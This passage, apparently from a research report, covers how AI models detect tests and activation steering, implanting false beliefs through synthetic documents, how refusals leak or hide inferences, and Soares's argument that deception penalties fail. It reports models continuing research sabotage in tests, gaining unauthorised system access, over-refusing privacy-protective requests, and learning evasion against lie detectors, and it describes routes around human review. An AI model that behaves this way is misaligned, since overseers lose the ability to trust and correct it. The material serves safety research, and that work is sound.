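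Reasoning also reduced the bias without any such sentence. One small model showed the bias in 85.6% of scenarios with reasoning off and 41.6% with it on. This could mean that reasoning helps models detect their own inconsistency, but Migliarini and colleagues warn that it may also help them detect that they are being tested. If so, some of the apparent improvement would disappear in real use.

### Models that notice the steering

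All these experiments assume that the model can't detect that someone has altered its activations. If it could, suppressing its belief that it is being tested would give it a new reason to hold that belief, because someone who edits a model's activations is quite likely to be testing it.

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to notice such edits. During training, they sometimes added the direction for a concept, such as "London", to the activations at one layer, and taught the model to report whether a concept had been added and which one. They tested the models on 121 concepts that weren't in the training data. The best model detected 95.5% of the additions, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. It never reported an addition when there was none.

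The ability was fairly narrow. In one model, detection stayed at 96% for directions computed much like those in training, but fell to about 1% for directions from a standard statistical method that pointed a different way. A developer could therefore avoid this kind of detector by choosing a different method. Detection also disappeared when the concept was added only weakly. The experiments added a concept at one layer, while Anthropic subtracts directions at every layer. These results therefore don't establish that a model trained this way would notice Anthropic's edits.

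Detecting the steering didn't help the models resist it. When the researchers steered towards wrong answers on factual questions, the share of trials that ended in the intended wrong answer rose from 14.1% to 39.6% for one model after detection training, and it also rose for the other four models they tested. Part of this increase occurred because the original models often produced nonsense under strong steering, which didn't count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained models kept writing fluently. The training also weakened the models' safeguards. One model that had complied with 1% of harmful requests complied with 23% after training, without any steering.

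Most models have not been trained to notice steering, and without that training they seldom do. But a model that could notice steering without being able to resist it would pose a problem for testers. The steering would still control its behaviour, so testers would learn little about how it behaves without steering, and the model would also know that something was being done to it.

### Making the test more realistic

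Developers can instead remove the clues that reveal a test. A model in a realistic enough test may still wrongly conclude that it is dealing with a real user, but it draws that conclusion from its evidence, without anyone interfering with its reasoning.

One approach is to build tests from real work. Anthropic made some of Sonnet 5's audit scenarios by continuing or reconstructing real coding sessions, and compared them with the original sessions. Anthropic's probes couldn't tell the two apart. Sonnet 5 did somewhat better when asked afterwards how likely each transcript was to be a test. It was best at spotting conversations in which the investigator had made up every message and tool result.

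Anthropic's probes gave a similar result for Mythos 5, scoring scenarios based on real sessions about the same as real sessions. But decoded activations and the model's own ratings both showed markedly more suspicion in the scenarios, and the three measures agreed only weakly across the audit. A developer who relied on the probes alone would think the realism problem was nearly solved.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Opus 5, published in Anthropic's system card for the model, found a larger gap between what models mention and what they can detect. When the institute used its new methods for making tests realistic, Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of runs in the main evaluation. But when the institute showed it real data next to a synthetic copy and asked which was which, it was right 95% of the time. Mythos 5 was right 88% of the time and Opus 4.7 72%, compared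 with 50% for guessing.

The 95% figure shows that the copies contain differences a model can find, and newer models are getting better at finding them. It is not the share of tests that Opus 5 recognizes as tests, because spotting a copy next to the original is much easier than becoming suspicious of a single transcript without being asked.

This makes good results harder to trust. In another of the institute's tests, a model takes over a task in which it appears to have already started sabotaging safety research. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 runs, while Mythos 5 did so in 13.6%. The institute says it can't be confident that such results reflect behaviour in real use, because the model may recognise the test and act on that without saying so.

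Some situations also look suspicious however carefully someone builds them. Anthropic had another model rate its audit scenarios from 1 to 10 for suspiciousness. A question about money and happiness got a 1, while a scenario in which a shopping assistant's user wants weapons-grade nuclear material got a 9 or 10. All the measures of test awareness rose with these ratings.

A model's suspicion during the test does little harm if it would be just as suspicious of a real request for nuclear material, because it would behave the same way in both cases. But if real emergencies don't make it suspicious, the test is misleading. Anthropic can't yet tell which is true because it has no reliable supply of real transcripts with comparable stakes, and waiting for real emergencies would be a bad way to collect them.

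### Training a model on documents from a false world

Steering lasts only as long as someone applies it, but developers can give a model a lasting false belief through synthetic document fine-tuning. They might do this to replace dangerous knowledge with harmless errors, or to see what a model does when it believes nobody is watching a certain channel.

The method has four steps:

1. The developer writes a description of a world in which the false claim is true.
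2. A language model lists documents that would exist in that world, such as news stories, textbook chapters and forum posts.
3. It writes a large number of them, many of which treat the claim as common knowledge.
4. The developer trains the target model on these documents as if they were ordinary text.

Slocum and colleagues compared training on documents with two simpler methods. One states the false fact in the prompt. The other, mechanistic editing, calculates a small change to the weights that store a particular fact. Training on documents often produced a deep belief, while neither of the simpler methods did. After this training, the model used the false fact in estimates that depended on it only through several logical steps, maintained it when told to examine its own beliefs or when someone argued against it, and represented it much as it represented things it knew.

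Document training failed on claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The resulting beliefs were brittle, and probes could distinguish them from genuine ones.

It is easy to see how a model could catch this particular lie. Under the real inverse square law, the time a planet takes to go round the Sun grows with its distance to the power of 1.5. Under an inverse cube law, it would grow with the square of the distance. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so:

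inverse square law: 5.2^1.5 ≈ 11.9 years

inverse cube law: 5.2² ≈ 27 years

Jupiter actually takes 11.9 years. A model that remembers this and can do the calculation has enough information to reject the false law, and it could run the same check on any other planet. To hide the error, the developer would have to change what the model believes about every planet's orbit and about the history of astronomy, since people measured the orbits long before Newton explained them.

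Plausible false claims are probably easier to make a model believe because they contradict less of what it has learned. A false baking temperature contradicts many recipes, but the right temperature is hard to calculate from other facts. A false detail about an obscure event contradicts even less. Repetition could also explain the difference, since models have read the correct law of gravity so often that a new set of documents may not outweigh it. The experiments don't separate these explanations. The distinction matters because more documents could overcome the effect of repetition, but they wouldn't make a false law of gravity consistent with Jupiter's orbit.

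### Changing one fact and leaving the rest

Mechanistic editing became popular because it seemed able to update a single fact, such as who a country's president is, with little compute. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that changing one fact usually requires changing others. If a model learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, it should also conclude that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother, and it shouldn't forget that Johnny Depp has other children.

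One benchmark contains 5,000 edits with questions about their consequences. Methods that edit the model's weights often got it to state the new fact but failed to change related answers consistently. For these small consequences, putting the new fact in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged worked best, because the model could then reason from the fact.

Slocum and colleagues found prompting weak, which is compatible with Cohen and colleagues' result because the two studies tested different things. Cohen and colleagues tested whether the model applied a fact it had no reason to dispute. Slocum and colleagues also tested whether it held on to a false claim when challenged.

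What should change after an edit isn't always clear, even in principle. The theory of belief revision treats accepting a new belief p as two steps:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

To revise a belief to p, a reasoner first gives up "not p" and whatever supports it, then adds p and everything that follows from it. As in unlearning, this first step, called contraction, is difficult because the reasoner has to choose which supporting facts to give up. Suppose a developer edits a model to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The model could conclude that someone moved the tower, that Gustave Eiffel built it there, or that Rome is in France. The edit gives it no reason to prefer one of these, and each would change different answers about tourism, engineering and history.

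*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that the field lacks a clear standard for cases where a model is made to believe something its evidence contradicts. It lists 12 open problems, including how to work out an edit's distant consequences and how to label facts that only make each other more or less likely. It also questions whether language models have beliefs that can be edited, since a model may be imitating many writers who disagree.

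Researchers built a dataset for a simple setting in which an ideal Bayesian reasoner determines the right probability for every statement after each edit. For example, if someone's place of education is evidence about their occupation, changing the first should shift the probability of the second by a definite amount. The language model they tested fell well short of this standard. People would fail it too, but without a standard, a developer can't tell whether an edit has had too few side effects or too many.

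### Does a false belief spread?

Yudkowsky's *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008) gives a general argument for expecting trouble. Every fact has causes and effects, so a lie conflicts with other facts, including some the liar has never heard of. Someone who tells a geologist that a driveway pebble came from a beach doesn't know what the geologist can learn from its shape and minerals. To keep the lie going, the liar has to invent more lies about whatever the geologist notices. In a follow-up essay, Yudkowsky adds that someone who defends a lie for long enough ends up attacking the rules of reasoning that would expose it.

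The argument is about what a careful investigator could find out, but language models often don't investigate. After a mechanistic edit, a model can say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and still give directions to it from Notre-Dame, because nothing makes it compare the two answers. The false belief then persists without changing related beliefs.

Document training fits the argument better. It works when the developer writes thousands of documents in advance containing the supporting lies, and it fails on a law of physics, which has too many consequences to rewrite. Arbitrary facts are an exception. If someone implants the wrong random password, it may not conflict with any other fact until somebody tries to log in.

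On this account, an implanted belief should become less stable as models get better at cross-checking their knowledge. Existing experiments test this only indirectly. The closest evidence is that Claude models are getting better at telling real data from synthetic copies, which are also false scenarios that someone has tried to make consistent. A developer who needs a strong model to keep a false belief should therefore choose a belief with few connections to the model's other knowledge, and test it again on every new model.

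Yudkowsky's second point suggests a worse outcome, in which the model keeps the belief because it learns to stop reasoning when it gets close to a contradiction. Mythos 5 did something loosely similar under steering when it wrote down a valid concern and then ignored it. The steering was temporary, so this doesn't show that the model had learned a bad habit, but no one would want to train a model to do this.

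### The cost to trust

Deceiving a model also affects whether it can believe what its developers tell it. In pre-release interviews, Mythos 5.1 told Anthropic that it accepted monitoring, adversarial testing and further training. It objected to anyone training it to deceive or covertly steering its values, and said it would not consent to training that shapes its reports about itself.

These answers are weak evidence of what the model wants, if it wants anything. They often included the caveat that the model might answer positively only because of its training. The target of the steering also matters. Briefly suppressing a model's belief that it is being tested is different from altering its values, but steering directions are too imprecise for a developer to be sure of doing only the first.

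Anthropic has also written that it wants Claude to be "well-informed about its situation", which is hard to reconcile with implanting false beliefs about that situation. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, the company says it cares about being honest with Claude but has to balance this against the need for artificial scenarios, because some behaviour is too dangerous to test for real. It hopes at least to find ways for Claude to trust it when that trust matters.

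Developers will find it difficult to convince a model that a warning is real if the same words also appear in tests. Suppose they put "this is not a test" into their tests as often as into real warnings. The sentence then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a model that reasons well should learn nothing from it. Developers would need another way to show that a warning is real, such as a channel they never use for tests.

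## Can a model be made to refuse an inference?

A developer who doesn't want to deceive a model can instead train or instruct it to refuse certain inferences. Suppose someone complains online about a junction on their commute where they always get stuck waiting to make a hook turn, an unusual way of turning across traffic that is common in Melbourne. A chatbot told not to infer where the writer lives could do three things. It could fail to draw the inference, never connecting the hook turn with Melbourne. It could withhold the inference, working out the city but not stating it. Or it could disregard the inference, working out the city but not letting it affect anything else, such as which adverts it shows.

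The evidence so far shows only that training on refusals teaches a model to withhold an answer. Such training rewards the model for writing something like "I can't help with that", and the model can get the reward whether or not it has inferred the answer.

A model that withholds an inference may still act on it, as models did with applicants' race in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* warns that social media platforms and other companies might make money from locations they infer from photos, which they could do without showing the locations to anyone.

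Under this report's working definition, a model that completely disregards an inference hasn't reached a conclusion, even if a probe can find "Melbourne" in its activations. But nobody can check every later decision to confirm that the inference didn't affect it.

### Reading personal traits from text

The hook turn example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which found that GPT-4 could name Melbourne from that one comment. The researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles and labelled up to eight traits for each by hand. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, ranging from 98% for sex to 63% for income, with location at 86%. It cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers. The researchers inferred the labels themselves, using forum names and sometimes a search engine, so the result measures agreement with careful human readers, who may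 sometimes have been wrong.

Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial tool that blanked out places, ages, organisations and similar details. GPT-4 still inferred location with 55% accuracy, down from about 86%. For the traits that people had found easiest to infer, its accuracy fell from 85% to 44%, but for the hardest it fell only from 69% to 62%. The tool removed direct statements but left indirect clues, such as local slang. Unlearning wouldn't help here either, because the clues are in the prompt.

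Models rarely refused these requests in 2023. Refusal rates ranged from 0% to 10.7% depending on the company. Many of the refusals from the company with the highest rate involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered an unrelated filter.

By 2026, models could often identify a person by name from their traits. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each person's posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, with direct identifiers removed. The agent correctly named 226 of 338 people and wrongly named 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. All 338 had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than someone trying to hide.

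The agent also identified nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. It gave two names that appeared to be wrong, and the other 22 cases were "refusals or abstentions". It would be useful to count refusals and abstentions separately, because a scientist the agent couldn't identify is safer than one it declined to name. The latter loses protection if someone finds a way around the refusal.

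Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking this misuse, because it can consist of ordinary-looking tasks such as summarising, searching and ranking. A model trained to refuse requests to unmask a stranger may never receive one. The person's identity may become clear only when another program combines the results, in which case no single response contains an inference to refuse.

### Locating photographs

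With photographs, the right response is often a less precise answer rather than a refusal. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (*Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, 2026) had people label 1,200 photos with the amount of detail a model should give: no location, a country or city, or the exact place. For example, a model can name the Las Vegas casino that has a replica of the Eiffel Tower, but it shouldn't give the location of a political protest, because that could expose the people in the photo.

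The researchers asked 14 models where each photo was taken. The best, OpenAI's o3, gave the right amount of detail 49.7% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. GPT-5 gave too much detail 47.6% of the time. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may behave better, but they are probably also better at recognising places.

Some models were better at judging what was appropriate than at acting on it. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to choose the right level of detail from a list, it was correct 65% of the time, but its ordinary answers matched the human label only 45% of the time. Seven of the eight proprietary models did better with the list than without it, while all six open models did worse. The list came with written guidelines, which may account for some of the improvement.

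In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked for this judgement in the activations of four open models with 3 to 11 billion parameters. A linear probe applied just before a model answered could predict the human label 54% to 59% of the time, while the models' own answers matched it 28% to 47% of the time. They concluded that the models represent the appropriate level of detail but don't reliably follow it. Unlike the models, though, the probe was trained on the human labels, so it may have learned to detect crowds or visible faces rather than a judgement by the model about privacy.

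Chen and colleagues then used a similar reading of the activations to decide whether to steer each answer towards vagueness, for sensitive photos, or towards detail, for landmarks. The share of answers with too much detail fell from 44% to 31% on one Qwen model and from 41% to 28% on a Llama model. This is useful, but the steering only changes how precisely a model states a location. The experiment didn't test whether a steered model that answered "somewhere in Europe" still represented the street internally.

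### How much a refusal hides

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MultiPriv*, provide the best evidence that refusals can hide an ability that is still there. They invented 40 people and made images and documents about each, such as faces, identity cards and travel records. They then tested whether models could link the pieces to the right person. Refusals counted as failures, but the researchers also calculated accuracy on only the questions that each model answered:

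| Model | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when it answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 87% | 88% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 87% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 92% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 91% | 45% |

GPT-5 looks about half as capable as Qwen3-VL on the overall figures, but it was slightly more accurate on the questions it answered. Its 91% accuracy on those questions could overstate its ability if it refused mainly the ones it would have got wrong, so its true ability could be anywhere from about 46% to above 90%.

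Another result suggests it is nearer the top of that range. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-5 reason for longer, its refusals rose from 30% to 68% and its overall accuracy fell from 50% to 10%. More reasoning is unlikely to have made it that much worse at linking documents, and the reasoning versions of the Qwen models did slightly better than the ordinary ones. The extra reasoning probably made GPT-5 more likely to identify the task as sensitive.

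GPT-5 may have refused some questions as soon as it recognised a request about someone's identity, without working out the answer. In those cases, the refusal did prevent the inference, but a differently worded request might not trigger a refusal. GPT-5 refused 56% of the questions in Chinese and 43% in English, although the underlying tasks were the same.

*MMPB* (2025) reports that models sometimes answer "Unknown" when asked whether a certain person is in a photo, even after seeing a reference picture of that person. GPT-4o attributed this to safety rules against confirming identities, not to a lack of ability. Its explanation is weak evidence that safety rules caused the answer, because a model can repeat what it has read about AI companies' policies without any access to the cause of its own answer.

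Refusals can also block people who are trying to protect their privacy. In *PriCBMs* (2026), researchers asked models to list the kinds of private information visible in a photo, which someone might want to check before posting it. Models running on a company's servers often refused, while open models running on the researchers' own computers answered for every image.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

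Suppose an employer asks a medical database whether a job applicant has cancer. If the system answers "no" for applicants without cancer and refuses to answer for the others, the employer can infer from a refusal that the applicant has cancer.

A less consistent system leaks less, but it still leaks. Suppose that 10% of applicants have the disease, and that a chatbot with access to their records refuses for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18:

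odds after a refusal = 1/9 × 18 = 2

probability = 2/3 ≈ 67%

The refusal has raised the probability from 10% to 67%. To reveal nothing, the system has to refuse equally often whether the answer is yes or no, which means withholding many harmless answers.

Database security researchers call the general approach to this problem controlled query evaluation. *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025) develops it further. The system has a list of secrets and a log of what the user knows, including every answer so far. Before each answer, a program called a censor checks what the user could infer from it. If the answer would expose a secret, the system either refuses or lies.

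Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, assume that the user knows both the list of secrets and the censor's rules. They define confidentiality by comparing possible databases. A secret is safe if the user's questions would have produced exactly the same answers from some other database in which the secret is not true. When every question has a yes-or-no answer, a censor that may only refuse can achieve this by refusing a question q if

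log + q implies a secret, or log + not-q implies a secret

The censor checks both possibilities, whichever is true, so that a refusal doesn't reveal which answer was the dangerous one.

### Three questions about one employee

An example adapted from Biskup and Weibert shows how refusing and lying differ. An employer can query a health database about an employee, Dana. The employer already knows that anyone on the sick list has at least one of cancer, HIV and flu. The secrets are that Dana has cancer and that Dana has HIV. In fact, Dana is on the sick list and has only cancer.

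| Question | Truth | Censor that may only refuse | Censor that may only lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Dana on the sick list? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does Dana have flu? | No | No | Yes (a lie) |
| Does Dana have HIV? | No | Refuses | No |

The censor that refuses can answer the first two questions truthfully, because after them the employer knows only that Dana has cancer, HIV or both. It refuses the third question because "yes" would reveal that Dana has HIV and "no" would reveal that Dana has cancer. The censor would have given the same three responses if Dana had only HIV, so the employer can't be sure about the cancer.

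A censor that may lie but not refuse to answer has to plan further ahead. If it truthfully said that Dana didn't have flu, either answer to the third question would lead the employer to believe a secret. Biskup and Weibert (2005), in *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases*, call this a hopeless situation. To avoid it, the censor has to treat "cancer or HIV" as a secret too, so it lies about the flu. It can then truthfully deny the HIV without the employer noticing that anything is missing.

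They also describe a combined censor that is allowed to both lie and refuse. It lies when a safe lie is available and refuses only when every answer would do harm. It would respond to these three questions just as the refusal-only censor does. But if the employer asked about HIV first, the combined censor could truthfully say "no", while the refusal-only censor would have to decline.

Refusing has kept both secrets by the formal definition. But the employer still knows that Dana has at least one of two serious diseases, which may be enough for it to deny her a promotion. An administrator could add "cancer or HIV" to the list of secrets, but would have to think of that in advance.

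If a model says it doesn't know where a photo was taken when it has no idea, but refuses to answer when it has recognised the place, a stalker can infer from a refusal that the photo is worth investigating. To prevent this kind of leak from a database, Biskup and Weibert have their censor sometimes refuse even when the database has no answer.

A chatbot is much harder to protect than a database. Its developer can't log everything a user knows, and the user can open a second account to ask the third question. Most personal clues also make a conclusion more likely without proving it, so there is no clear point at which an answer becomes unsafe. The censor also has to draw the forbidden inference itself, because otherwise it couldn't detect that denying HIV would expose the cancer. Controlled query evaluation can therefore withhold an inference from the user, but it can't prevent the system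 from drawing it.

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by refusing a whole topic. If a model declines every request to name a stranger in a photo, whether or not it recognises the face, its refusals reveal nothing about who is in the picture. However, it also declines harmless requests.

### Open and silent limits

A silent limit is more like a lie than a refusal, because the user gets an answer without knowing that the developer has weakened it. Anthropic announced such limits in June 2026 for its model Claude Fable 5. They applied to requests for help with developing the most advanced language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train models. The topic of the request triggered these limits, rather than anything the model had concluded, but they still illustrate the problem with keeping a limit secret.

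The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the model's system card. Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective by changing the prompt, steering its activations or applying a small amount of extra training, without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. When a request triggered the limits on biology or cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic openly passed it to a weaker model.

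Keeping safeguards secret does have an advantage. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, frb1 reposted Anthropic's explanation that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust and take time to build. Invisible ones can be narrower, so they affect fewer legitimate requests.

But the limits create doubt about the answers to far more than the 3 in 10,000 requests they would affect. An engineer who gets a poor answer about training a model on several machines can't tell whether the problem is hard, the model has made a mistake or Anthropic has weakened the answer. Fortune (2026) reported critics' view that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't. Biskup and Weibert similarly prefer refusal in hospitals because doctors need to be able to rely on the answers they do get.

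After researchers protested, Anthropic reversed the policy but kept the limits in place. It told Fortune that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that developers using its API would see a reason. The company apologised in a statement to Wired, saying that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

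### Laws against inference

The European Union has made some inferences illegal. Article 5 of its AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The second ban exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, and some uses by law enforcement. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

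The European Commission's guidelines distinguish observation from inference. As Biometric Update explains, a system recognises emotion if it concludes that a person is happy, but not if it only detects a smile. The distinction is clear in principle, but an employer could buy a smile detector and infer happiness without AI.

The emotion ban is also narrower than it sounds. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger. The law firm CMS notes that a call centre may still track its customers' emotions by voice, and that the ban doesn't cover detecting pain or tiredness, or inferring emotions from text. So an employer who has a model search staff emails for signs of anger wouldn't break this rule. The inferences that Staab and colleagues tested fall outside both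 bans because they were drawn from Reddit comments, which aren't biometric data, but data protection law may still restrict such inferences.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. It also lists a newer ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who haven't consented. That ban is an action-level control. The Commission's guidelines on the earlier bans aren't binding, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means.

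A regulator can examine what a company sells a system to do, what the system displays and which decisions follow from it, so it can pursue a company that acts on an inference without stating it. In another of the Bundesnetzagentur's examples, a social media platform uses photos to guess people's sexual orientation and choose adverts for them. An inference that nobody asked for is much harder to regulate. A general-purpose model that summarises a video meeting might represent an employee as angry because of their face and voice, then leave this out of the summary. It is unclear whether that would break the law, and a regulator who saw only the summary could not tell that the model had made the inference.

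## What does training against a conclusion do to a capable reasoner?

Refusal training only affects what a model writes. A developer with a good enough probe could penalise the model for reaching a conclusion, even if the model never writes it. The obvious conclusion to penalise is "it would help to deceive the people supervising me".

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares (2023) argues that training a model against deceptive thoughts is likely to fail once the model reasons well enough. He wrote the essay after talking to researchers at large AI companies who thought that simply training AI not to be deceptive had a decent chance of working. Two already familiar objections to their plan were that the developers' tools might miss deceptive thoughts, and that training against the thoughts they detect might make the remaining ones harder to read. Soares's objection would apply even if the tools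 worked on every deceptive thought that came up in training.

### Soares's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI pursues some goal, and deceiving its operators would in fact help it reach that goal.
2. This is a fact about the world, like the fact that a certain bridge is the quickest way across a river. It can be true even if the AI has no particular urge to deceive.
3. Developers train the AI to drop any thought that they can recognise as deceptive or as a step towards deception.
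4. To be useful, the AI also needs general ways of solving problems, such as simplifying a problem or translating it into another form. None of these is deceptive in itself.
5. When something blocks its goal, the AI tries these methods in new combinations. Sooner or later, one combination produces a plan that has the benefits of deception but contains no thought that the AI has learned to drop.

The argument therefore holds only if the AI has a goal that conflicts with what its operators want, it has a general ability to search for solutions, and the penalty applies only to recognisable thoughts. Suppressing "I should deceive them" may fail because the rest of the AI's knowledge still implies that deception would work, just as other facts can still imply a deleted birth year.

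Soares illustrates this with a deliberately fanciful story. An AI is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and it sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory run by people. It notices that longer instructions lead to longer delays. This happens because people stop to review them, but the AI has learned to drop thoughts about human review. It also doesn't remember the times operators rejected its instructions. From the delays it does remember, it extrapolates a more than 1% chance that a very long message would lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

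The AI tries to work out which instructions cause delays, but its reasoning keeps breaking off. It treats this as a malfunction and falls back on a method that has worked for other problems. It redescribes the situation as a network of points and weighted links, as it does for strategy games, and searches for the best path. The answer is to send a dozen or so small requests first, then the long one on a particular weekday. This plan avoids careful review, though the AI never thought about deceiving anyone. When it translates the plan back into laboratory terms, it can't see why it didn't think of the plan directly, so it starts looking for the fault in its reasoning.

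Soares doesn't expect any real AI to think like this, but he argues that methods good enough to design a new organism can combine in far more ways than developers can foresee. Developers could extend the penalty to networks of points and links, but this might make the AI worse at strategy games and at routing traffic through a network. The AI might also write a new AI to do the task, without copying over its own restrictions. The penalty wouldn't apply, because leaving them out isn't a deceptive thought.

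He sees two ways to solve the problem. Developers could ensure that deception doesn't serve the AI's goals, so that the AI could consider the question freely and correctly decide against it. Or they could ensure that the AI never combines its methods in ways that lead to deception. He thinks the second is possible in principle, but only if developers understand the AI's thinking far better than they need to just to penalise it. They might have to approve the subjects the AI thinks about and have people review every new combination of ideas that suddenly makes its goal look easier to reach.

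### How much can a barrier deter?

A barrier can be useful without being absolute. Any reasoner ignores plans that would take too long to find, and a trained aversion might deter it in the same way a very long calculation would. If avoiding review would save an AI ten hours of waiting, but finding a way to avoid it without any forbidden thought would take 100 hours, the AI would do better to accept the review.

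This deterrent gets weaker as AI improves. The ten-hour wait stays the same because it depends on human reviewers, but an AI that reasons 20 times as fast would find the detour in five hours. It could also reuse the detour for every later request. Barriers of this kind probably only delay the AI, as deleting supporting facts does.

Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, asked in a comment on a draft of the essay why the AI's easiest way around the barrier would be something as exotic as a network search rather than something more mundane. Soares called this a fine question but didn't fully answer it. The answer matters because developers would be more likely to notice a mundane evasion during testing, when they could still do something about it.

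Xu also thought that most people who want non-deceptive AI plan to go beyond penalising deceptive behaviour and train it to report its internal workings faithfully. Soares replied that shallow training in honest reporting would run into a similar problem. An AI may understand its own reasoning well but not care about reporting it.

### Could a model endorse its own aversion?

In the laboratory story, the AI applies all of its intelligence to the bacterium and none to honesty. Some of Soares's readers objected that an AI might come to endorse the aversion it learned in training. It would then check its own plans for anything misleading and be suspicious of a timetable that happened to avoid review. Similarly, an accountant who cares about honest books not only avoids the word "fraud" but also asks whether a colleague's clever restructuring that makes a loss disappear would mislead the shareholders.

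One might expect the AI's main goal to push out the aversion, since honesty sometimes gets in the way of research. But two competing aims can be stable together. Suppose an agent divides its effort between research, r, and honesty, h, where r + h = 1, and values the result at

log r + log h

An even split gives log 0.5 + log 0.5 ≈ −1.39, while 90% research and 10% honesty gives about −2.41. The value falls without limit as honesty approaches zero, so this agent has no reason to give up honesty, however much it cares about research.

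The example proves that a stable balance is possible, but not that penalties would produce one. Training can penalise only the deception it detects, so an AI might learn to avoid getting caught instead of avoiding deception. Deception is also hard to define precisely. It is easier to check whether a protein folds correctly than whether leaving out a detail misled someone. An AI with a sharply defined research goal and a loose collection of aversions might well treat the aversions as obstacles, as the AI in the story does. Both this view and the more hopeful one are guesses about how future systems will learn.

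### Where would the goal come from?

The assumption about the AI's goal is the easiest part of the argument to doubt. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text and then by playing a helpful assistant. It isn't obvious that this would make a model determined to finish a bacterium no matter what. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

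The argument also applies to a goal that lasts only as long as one task. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, including the test in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

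This supports a modest form of the assumption, since a model can apparently put too much weight on finishing an exercise without having any long-term plan. It doesn't support the rest of the argument. Anthropic had deliberately left the models' cybersecurity safeguards off for the tests, and nothing suggests that the models got around a trained aversion to deception.

### Training with a lie detector

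Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector influences training and lying is rewarded. They generated about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one, a glitch has caused an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive reply denies it happened.

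Developers have a financial reason to try such training. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk about the experiment, Cundy (2025) points out that checking one coding agent's transcript thoroughly for deception could cost thousands of dollars. The experiment therefore simulates a developer who pays experts to label 5% of the conversations and trains a probe on those labels. The probe then screens the rest and sends the replies it flags to an expert, who prefers truthful ones. The other replies go to a cheaper reviewer, who can't spot lies and tends to prefer them.

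The researchers gave a truthful reply a value of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. The chance that a reviewer prefers the lie to the truth is then

e^(value of lie) / (e^(value of lie) + e^(value of truth))

This comes to 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. (The paper gives 5% for detected lies, which would fit a value of −2.)

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these preferences with two methods. In GRPO, the model writes several replies to each question, and training reinforces the ones that score best. In DPO, the model learns only from the fixed pairs of replies in the dataset.

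GRPO produced a mostly honest model when the detector caught 95% of lies, with 8% of the model's replies deceptive. When the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies, more than 85% of replies were deceptive (Cundy said over 80% in a talk), including 93% with a detector that caught 57%. DPO was much less sensitive to the detector's quality and kept deception under 25% with realistic detectors.

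A short calculation shows that the models trained with a poor detector had learned more than to lie often. If a model told lies like those in the dataset, and the detector caught a share t of them, the average value of a lie would be

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

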